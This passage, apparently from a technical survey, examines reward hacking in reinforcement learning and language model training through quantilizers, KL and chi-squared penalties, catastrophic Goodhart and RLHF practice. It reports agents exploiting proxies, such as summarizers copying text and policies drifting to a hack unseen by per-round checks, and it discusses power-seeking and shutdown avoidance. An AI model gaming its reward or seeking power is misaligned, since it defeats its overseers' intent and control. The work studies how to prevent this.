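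- Video Pinball: the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 demonstrations.

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The agent exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the agent in every task.

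The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was substantially better, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. In theory, they should have succeeded in Video Pinball, the one task where the proxy never underrates performance. Carey notes that the guarantees apply to an exact quantilizer, while these networks learned from a limited sample. A sample of one percent of the demonstrations is about 38 for Hopper but only four for Video Pinball, which is probably too few to learn a game from.

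These experiments show that a quantilizer can avoid exploits that an unrestrained optimizer finds. They provide little evidence about whether a quantilizer is better than a KL penalty, because neither study included an agent with a KL penalty toward the same reference policy.

### Objections

#### A quantilizer is an optimizer with a short output

One objection to quantilizers is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from π₀, one from the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so an optimizer can identify it with roughly log₂(1/q) bits. This is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = 10⁻⁶. If so, anyone who doubts that limiting an AI's output to a few bits would make it safe has the same reason to doubt quantilizers.

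The equivalence is real, but it depends on the list of strategies. An optimizer that picks the best of n strategies drawn from π₀ does best-of-n sampling and has the same ceiling of n on every ratio. If π₀ consists of things people ordinarily do, the optimizer uses its few bits to choose among those things. The argument for danger needs a reference distribution that gives substantial probability to short programs in general, including harmful ones. The objection therefore shows that a quantilizer's safety comes from π₀ and the size of q, and that the sampling procedure adds none.

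#### Harm that ordinary actions share

A ceiling of 1/q does not protect against a harm that the reference policy already causes often. If a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user and the proxy ranks them highest, a 0.1-quantilizer flatters the user every time. The expected harm rises tenfold, the most the bound allows. A KL cap of 2.3 nats would also allow this, so this weakness is no reason to prefer the KL penalty.

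According to MIRI, a related weakness is that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Many human actions could fit this description if their distant consequences are large. The earlier example with hidden harms and benefits of 1,000 is a simple case.

Designers can put a shared harm in the objective if they can measure it, but combining it with everything else in one score may be awkward. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a quantilizer's single score as too restrictive for many applications. Its agent keeps several expected totals within an acceptable range, like a shopper who has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. This helps with harms that somebody has thought to measure, but the quantilizer's guarantee was meant for unforeseen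 ones.

#### Repeated decisions

The factor 1/q applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately at q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under π₀. The KL divergence grows only from 2.3 to 23 nats, but protection against rare events depends on how large the probability ratio can get.

If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision, the expected total is at most 1/q times the reference policy's expected total. If the harm comes from a combination of decisions, this bound is not guaranteed. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades could encode a harmful program that random trading would almost certainly never produce.

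Quantilizing the whole sequence at once avoids this problem. With two decisions and q = 1/8, quantilizing each decision separately can make some pairs of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, while quantilizing them jointly keeps the limit at eight. For a language model, this means ranking complete answers instead of individual words. It is much harder for an agent that acts over months, since it would have to sample and score entire courses of action in advance. Joint quantilization also leaves little room for improvement, because the agent's entire course of action can diverge from the base distribution by only ln(1/q) nats.

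#### Power-seeking

The last objection concerns agents that gain resources or avoid shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency isn't limited to perfect maximizers. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them because two of the three outcomes require survival.

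The key condition is whether the agent can be retargeted. Suppose that for every utility function that makes the agent favour death, n distinct rearrangements of the same utilities make it favour survival. Then at least n times as many utility functions lead to survival as to death. Choosing outcomes uniformly at random also satisfies this condition trivially, but always choosing death does not. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

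A quantilizer with a uniform reference policy has the same tendency. With an uneven reference policy, rearranging the utilities may not be enough to change the outcome. If π₀ chooses death 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time, a 0.5-quantilizer still chooses death at least 96% of the time, whatever the utilities are. If the reference policy seizes resources once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. This limit holds for every goal, however many goals the theorem shows to favour power.

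That protection weakens as the agent becomes more useful. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable, since a general-purpose agent has to change its behaviour when its goal changes. A quantilizer responds more strongly to its goal as q falls, and the ceiling on its power-seeking rises by the same factor of 1/q.

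## Heavy-tailed errors and other measures of distance

The σ√(2K) limit on how much a KL budget can change holds only if extreme values are rare enough under the reference policy. When extreme proxy scores are more common than that, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Limiting some other measures of distance prevents it, because they penalize large probability ratios more heavily.

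### Catastrophic Goodhart

Let F̄(u) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy has a proxy reward above u. The reward is heavy-tailed if F̄ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tu)·F̄(u) grows without limit as u increases, for every positive t. Lognormal distributions and power laws such as F̄(u) = u⁻³ are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and so is any reward with a fixed maximum.

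A heavy-tailed reward has no tilted policy, because Z is infinite for every positive α. The free energy therefore has no maximum, whatever the penalty per nat.

The proof by Kwa and colleagues constructs policies that exploit this. Shift the rewards so that their average under π₀ is zero, choose a target gain c, and choose a threshold t larger than c. The new policy gives the answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, raising all of them by the same factor and lowering all other answers by another factor. As t grows:

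- The average reward rises by at least c in the limit, because a probability of c/t on rewards above t contributes more than c.
- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/F̄(t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero.

With an exponential tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) is proportional to t, and the divergence levels off above zero instead.

Suppose scores start at 1 and F̄(u) = u⁻³, which makes the average score 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

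| Threshold t | Probability above t under π₀ | New probability above t | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, 0.87, a policy could gain only 0.17 with a divergence of 0.020 nats, compared with 15 here. Raising the new probability from 10/t to t⁻⁰·⁸ makes the average reward grow without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. The result also applies to language models, because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

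If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's as the divergence vanishes. For a true reward with σ = 1, a divergence of 0.020 nats can change the average by at most 0.20. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, and its whole gain in proxy reward comes from a rare answer with an extremely high score, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this case. The outcome can be worse if the harms themselves are heavy-tailed, because applying the theorem to −V shows that no positive KL budget then limits the expected loss.

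### Selection by a threshold

For independent light-tailed errors, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues find the same difference between light and heavy tails in an optimizer that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. In this setting, the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true reward of the selected answers without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average returns to its value without selection as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from the error alone and so carries no information about the true reward. The proof of this second result needs a condition slightly stronger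 than heavy tails.

A quantilizer with a moderate q can still do well. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of answers have proxy errors so large that they outrank all the others. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses those answers 10% of the time and gains 1.62 in true reward, compared with 1.75 under a perfect proxy. A 0.01-quantilizer always chooses them and gains nothing. An optimizer with a KL cap of 2.3 nats, the divergence of the 0.1-quantilizer, would choose them about 64% of the time and gain almost nothing, because favoring them raises the expected proxy score more than any other change with the same divergence.

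### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and calculated the Hill estimator, a statistic that stabilizes when the tail follows a power law. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

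Their search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that would yield a policy like those in the proof. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats but raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary scores from two small models, but weaker evidence about the extremes. A sample of 16,000 texts contains few events rarer than one in ten thousand, while the policies in the proof rely on events far rarer than that. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, although a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error.

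Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of the true reward. They also point out that the harmful policies are not the only optimum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed penalty, they think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which might also raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a KL cap, because a policy that has a rare exploit can make the exploit's score more extreme without using more of the allowed divergence.

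A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If the developer clips the scores in the example at 10, no policy can gain more than 0.9 at 0.020 nats. Clipping has a drawback when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were bounded.

### Penalizing squared probability ratios

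The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare answer common:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a)·( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²

The policy in the third row of the table above has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about one million. With a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence, no policy could raise the average score in that example by more than 0.87.

This limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If s is the standard deviation of the error Z = U − V under π₀, its average can change by at most s·√χ², and therefore

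true gain ≥ proxy gain − s·√χ²

The corresponding KL bound requires a sub-Gaussian parameter, which doesn't exist for heavy-tailed errors. The bound here requires only that the error have finite variance, though a sample that misses the rare large errors will still underestimate that variance.

With a penalty of (λ/2)·χ², the best policy multiplies each reference probability by

π(a)/π₀(a) = max( 0, (U(a) − c)/λ )

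where c makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now increases linearly with the score instead of exponentially. If the scores span a range R, no answer becomes more than 1 + R/λ times as likely, whereas the limit under a KL penalty is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

In the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and a disastrous answer, the chi-squared policy at the best λ chooses the good answer 98% of the time and the disastrous one 2% of the time, for a true reward of 0.78. The best KL-penalized policy gets 0.18. The chi-squared policy can also overoptimize, and at λ = 0.011 its true reward is −0.10.

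In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues use the χ² divergence to deal with a shortage of preference data. A reward model that learns from pairs of answers drawn from π₀ is accurate on average under π₀. They show that its error under another policy grows at most in proportion to √(1 + χ²), so the χ² divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to that policy.

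In their main example, a baseline answer has reference probability 0.5 and true reward 0.5. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and all remaining answers are worthless. With 1,000 comparisons, each rare answer has a reference probability of one in 2,000, so the data may well contain neither, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, the KL-penalized policy chooses the worthless rare answer at least as often as the baseline whenever β is below about 0.07. A chi-squared policy with λ = 0.03 chooses the baseline 99% of the time.

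A larger KL coefficient would also work in this example. At β ≈ 0.145, the KL policy chooses the baseline 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore give a more elaborate construction in which the KL policy either overoptimizes or is too cautious at every β.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies KL and chi-squared penalties together. They prove that, with a suitable coefficient, the trained policy's shortfall against any given policy shrinks roughly like √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is one plus the given policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy π₀. C equals 1 for π₀, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than π₀. For methods that use only a KL penalty, the amount of data needed depends on the least well-covered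 policy that training could choose.

The theorem assumes that people's choices are noisy but follow the true reward, so it covers errors from having too little data. If the people who compare answers consistently prefer flattery, more comparisons will only teach the policy to flatter.

### A scale of strictness

KL, chi-squared and the quantilizer's cap on the largest ratio all belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order r greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

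D_r = (1/(r − 1)) · ln E_π[ (π/π₀)^(r−1) ]

As r approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At r = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as r approaches infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. It never decreases as r rises, so a limit of 1 nat is stricter at a higher order:

| Quantity limited to 1 nat | Order | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | What must be finite under π₀ to limit the average error |
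|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 9.5% | The average of exp(tZ) for some t > 0 |
| ln(1 + χ²) | 2 | 0.13% | The variance of Z |
| ln(largest ratio) | ∞ | 0.00027% | The average size of Z |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study rewards whose tails fall roughly like exp(−u^θ), which are heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. They prove that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the reward finite in the heavy-tailed case, whereas a KL limit does not. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial text, higher orders also brought the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did.

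Stricter measures also forgo more value when a rare answer is excellent. In the earlier variant where the disastrous answer is instead worth +10, the chi-squared policy gets 1.18 at 2.3 nats of KL divergence, close to the quantilizer's 1.09 and far below the tilted policy's 3.2.

Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of answers, is a weaker limit than KL divergence. Moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the optimizer moves it from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest-scoring one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the three-answer example, optimizing under a limit of 0.1 raises the probability of the disastrous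 answer from 0.1% to 10.1% and lowers the true reward to −0.91, and no positive limit improves on the reference policy. A total variation limit also permits actions that the reference policy never takes, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

An agent that acts over many steps can choose actions much like the reference policy's and still end up in very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses barely change the distribution of actions, but over time they move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

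They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions the reference policy visits. If s_U and s_V are the two rewards' standard deviations there, and χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures, they prove that

(true gain)/s_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain)/s_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

In the three-answer example, r is 0.53, and the bound guarantees that the best chi-squared policy has a true reward of at least 0.46. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) call this guarantee weak in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation. Their formula raises the guarantee to 0.78, which is the policy's actual true reward. They also report that their method has better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

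Both guarantees require the correct r. A developer who checked 100 answers in this example would probably find no disastrous ones and estimate r as 1, and the formula sets no penalty when r is 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty based only on action distributions cannot give such a guarantee in every environment, whichever divergence of this general type it uses. In their counterexample, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return. Doubling the tiny chance of that move hardly changes the agent's action distribution, but it raises the share of time the agent spends in the bad state from one half to nearly two thirds.

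They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
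| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement comes from switching from an action penalty to an occupancy penalty, and the choice between KL and chi-squared makes little difference. Only the gridworld shows a large benefit from chi-squared. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so the only choice is which divergence to use. Chi-squared is ahead there by 0.13, which is less than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results across runs. The comparison also relies on coefficients chosen with knowledge of the true reward. Developers would also have trouble computing occupancy divergences, which usually have no formula.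 Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate them.

### A test in robot planning

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compares KL and chi-squared penalties in simulated robots that replan at every step. The planner samples 256 sequences of 20 actions around the plan proposed by a policy cloned from demonstrations. A reward model trained on preference labels scores the sequences, and the robot executes the first action of their weighted average. Exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty and linear weights to a chi-squared penalty.

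They prove that if the planner knows only the standard deviation σ of the scoring error across its proposals, chi-squared weights with λ√χ² = σ give the best guaranteed result. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain. They estimate σ by checking how many of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals the reward model orders correctly.

The table gives the average true return under a very weak penalty (λ = 0.01) and under the calibrated rule, which also averages five reward models:

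| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated chi-squared | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Changing the divergence at a fixed λ helps only on HalfCheetah. At equal distances from the proposals, the two rules have similar true returns, so chi-squared weights help mainly by staying closer to the proposals. Calibrating λ makes a much larger difference, but largely because it makes the planner search less. With human labels, the calibrated planner does not search at all. Hopper is the only task in the table where the calibrated planner beats the cloned policy.

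These failures did not show up in ordinary accuracy tests. The reward model trained on human labels ordered 97% of held-out pairs correctly, the highest figure in the study, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs with exponential weights.

The calibration results depend on an oracle that ranks the 100 pairs by true return. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs, because the calibration could not detect errors that the person shared with the reward model. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any change in the weights. When half of the 500 synthetic drawer labels came from those trajectories, the return under exponential weights rose from 504 to 834.

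## The KL penalty in language model training

Developers built a KL penalty into language model training, although chi-squared penalties and quantilizers give better guarantees against rare disasters. They had several reasons for it at first, only one of which concerned errors in the reward.

### The penalized reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles in ways that people preferred. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training reward was

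R(x, y) = U(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Averaged over the policy's own answers, this is the free energy.

The log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens (words or parts of words), so the software can subtract the penalty token by token and add the proxy reward at the end. At β = 0.1, a token with probability 10% under the new policy and 1% under the reference lowers the reward by 0.23, and a token that is less likely under the new policy than under the reference raises it.

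Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task, because people compared story continuations only on style, and coherence and relevance had to come from the reference policy.

For summaries they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset. However, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In other experiments they therefore chose a target divergence K and let a controller adjust β after each update:

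e = (KL − K)/K, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the divergence is above its target and falls when it is below. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates. The target was 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones.

The controller makes the penalty behave much like a cap at K. Multiplying all the scores by ten no longer changes the outcome, because β eventually rises to match. But the controller also lowers β when the policy has moved less than K, and keeps it lower until the policy moves further, even if there is no good reason for it to. A bounded proxy also no longer limits how much more likely a single answer can become, because that limit requires a fixed β.

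Controllers can also react too late. In an experiment with an adaptive penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall midway through training. By then, the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues also compared the trained policy with the theoretical optimum, the tilted policy. They estimated the tilted policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(U/β). After two million training continuations, the trained policy got clearly less reward than the tilted policy at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison worked only at small divergences, because reweighting takes too many samples at larger ones.

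### Summarization and InstructGPT

In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a model already trained to write summaries as the reference. They again wanted the penalty to keep summaries varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on.

By the time OpenAI developed InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the stated reason for the KL penalty had become mitigating overoptimization of the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a penalty applied at each token. Values of 0 and 2 for β worked poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty did not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities, so the developers added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting text from its original training data.

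The penalty did little to prevent errors that came from the people giving the feedback. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of their output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, probably because they used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so the policy could copy more without diverging far from it.

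Ziegler and colleagues also tried updating the reward model while they trained the policy. They collected new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrained the reward model 19 times. This improved summaries but made quality control harder, and they recommended collecting comparisons in large batches instead. Fresh comparisons reduce the need to keep the policy near π₀, at least when the reward model's errors come from a lack of data.

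### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, the method that χPO modifies. DPO optimizes the same penalized objective without reinforcement learning. It starts from the reward that a tilted policy implies, which also appeared in the proof that tilting maximizes free energy:

U(x, y) = β·ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β·ln Z(x)

The policy and the reference therefore determine the reward, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO assumes, as most reward models do, that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) shows how the Z terms then cancel, which leaves this loss for each comparison that y₁ won:

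−ln σ( β·ln( π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) ) − β·ln( π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ) )

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ three times out of four. The implied difference in reward is ln 3, and the best-fitting policy multiplies the reference odds of y₁ over y₂ by 3^(1/β). That factor is 3 at β = 1 and 59,049 at β = 0.1.

The equivalence holds only with enough data to estimate such preference rates. If the data contain a single comparison between two answers, the loss keeps falling as the winner's odds rise, whatever the value of β. β then sets no limit, and the developer has to rely on stopping training early. DPO also never samples from the new policy, so the developer has to measure that policy's KL divergence separately.

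### Estimators and their gradients

Reinforcement learning software has to estimate the KL divergence from the answers the policy writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two common formulas. If r is a token's reference probability divided by its new probability, they are

K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r

Both are correct on average. For the policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in Gans's example, they give:

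| Estimator | A | B | C | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.02 | −0.49 | 2.30 | 0.323 |
| K3 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 0.323 |

K3 is never negative, and its standard deviation here is about half that of K1, so many developers prefer it.

Training depends on the gradient, however, and a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy changes the average estimate by altering both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. The update reflects only the change in how often answers appear if developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and only the change in the estimates if they put it in the loss, which the software differentiates directly. The table's third column comes from working out both parts for each estimator. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* for two models, with seven and eight billion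 parameters, trained on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Placement | What the average update penalizes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) minus KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π), token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty's effect on the update averages to zero, so it only adds noise. If K3 is in the reward, the update rewards the policy for increasing KL(π₀ ‖ π), which grows without limit as the policy stops producing outputs that the reference produces. This incentive probably contributes to the collapse.

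Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, usually puts K3 in the loss. This trains stably, but it penalizes KL(π₀ ‖ π), whereas the theory uses KL(π ‖ π₀). The reversed penalty mainly discourages losing old behaviour and does little to prevent new behaviour. If KL(π₀ ‖ π) is limited to 1 nat, an event can happen up to 63% of the time under π, however rare it is under π₀. The same limit on KL(π ‖ π₀) holds a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%. In Gans's example at β = 0.04, the best policy under the reversed penalty chooses the hack 13% of the time instead of 6%, and its true reward is 0.80 instead of 0.86.

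*A Comedy of Estimators* found that K1 in the reward also produced better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, it averaged 16% and 4%. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss also corrects the gradient, and those versions beat K3 in the loss. The scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the correct gradient reduces overoptimization.

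### What β and the reported divergence measure

β is a price in units of reward, and those units vary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which takes its reward from changes in a smaller model, notes that its reward scale has no known conversion to the student's KL coefficient. It therefore adjusts the coefficient during training.

GRPO also changes the units of the reward. In the version that *DAPO* (2025) describes, it divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation across the sampled answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when one in a hundred is. The same β therefore penalizes departures from the reference model five times less on the harder prompt, relative to the original reward.

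Developers also report KL divergence in different units. The targets of Ziegler and colleagues apply to whole continuations of 24 tokens, so 10 nats is 0.42 nats per token. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller with a target of 0.15 nats per token. This looks stricter, but it depends on the length of the response:

| Response length | KL at 0.15 nats per token |
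|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 3.6 nats |
| 67 tokens | 10 nats |
| 1,000 tokens | 150 nats |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,500 nats |

A KL budget of 150 nats is enough to raise a response's probability from about 10⁻⁶⁵ to 1. With a budget that large, the theory's bounds on rare events rule out almost nothing.

A model's answers can also change a lot while the average divergence per token stays low. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, which rewards the model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The easiest way to raise this reward is to give the same final answer every time. The paper shows that a token-by-token penalty favours changing only the few tokens of the final answer, since changing the reasoning too would add to the penalty at every step. If the chosen answer originally had a probability of 2%, making it certain takes a divergence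 of 3.9 nats. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.004 nats per token, which a developer watching the average could easily miss. Conversely, a model that rewords its reasoning but reaches the same answers can have a very large divergence.

### How repeated training moves the limit

The penalty limits how far the trained model moves from a reference model. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, but Lambert notes in *Regularization* that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses training in which each round uses the previous round's optimum as its reference and the relative penalty stays the same.

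The effect follows from the formula for the tilted policy. After one round, π₁ is proportional to π₀·exp(U/β). The second round multiplies π₁ by exp(U/β) again, so π₂ is proportional to π₀·exp(2U/β). After k rounds,

πₖ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( k·U(x, y)/β )

A single round with a coefficient of β/k would have produced this policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same algebra to estimate the best policy at another β without training that policy.

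In Gans's example with β = 0.1, repeated rounds give:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | KL from previous round | KL from π₀ | Probability of hack | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.555 |

The twentieth round moves the policy by only 0.004 nats, but by then the policy usually produces the hack. A developer who checked the divergence within each round would see nothing unusual. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the total divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds, so ten rounds of 1 nat each put the policy 100 nats from π₀.

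The derivation assumes the same reward in every round. If developers train a new reward model each round, as the InstructGPT procedure allows, the exponent becomes the sum of the rewards divided by β. Errors specific to one reward model then partly cancel, while errors that all the reward models share add up. The derivation also assumes that each round reaches its optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a falling β and found that the two differ in practice.

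At the extreme, the reference can be the model that generated the current batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this version of the penalty in its GRPO baseline to keep the policy near the answers it is learning from. Without the penalty, GRPO's errors grew during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. This kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move over the course of training.

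### Reasoning models without the penalty

In 2025, several teams that trained models to reason through mathematics and programming problems removed the KL penalty. Their reward usually came from a rule that checked the final answer, so there was no learned reward model to overoptimize.

*DAPO* describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that omits the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length may diverge far from its starting point, so the penalty isn't necessary. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The system scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for its GRPO baseline. The paper attributes that gain to five other changes and doesn't test the removal of the penalty separately.

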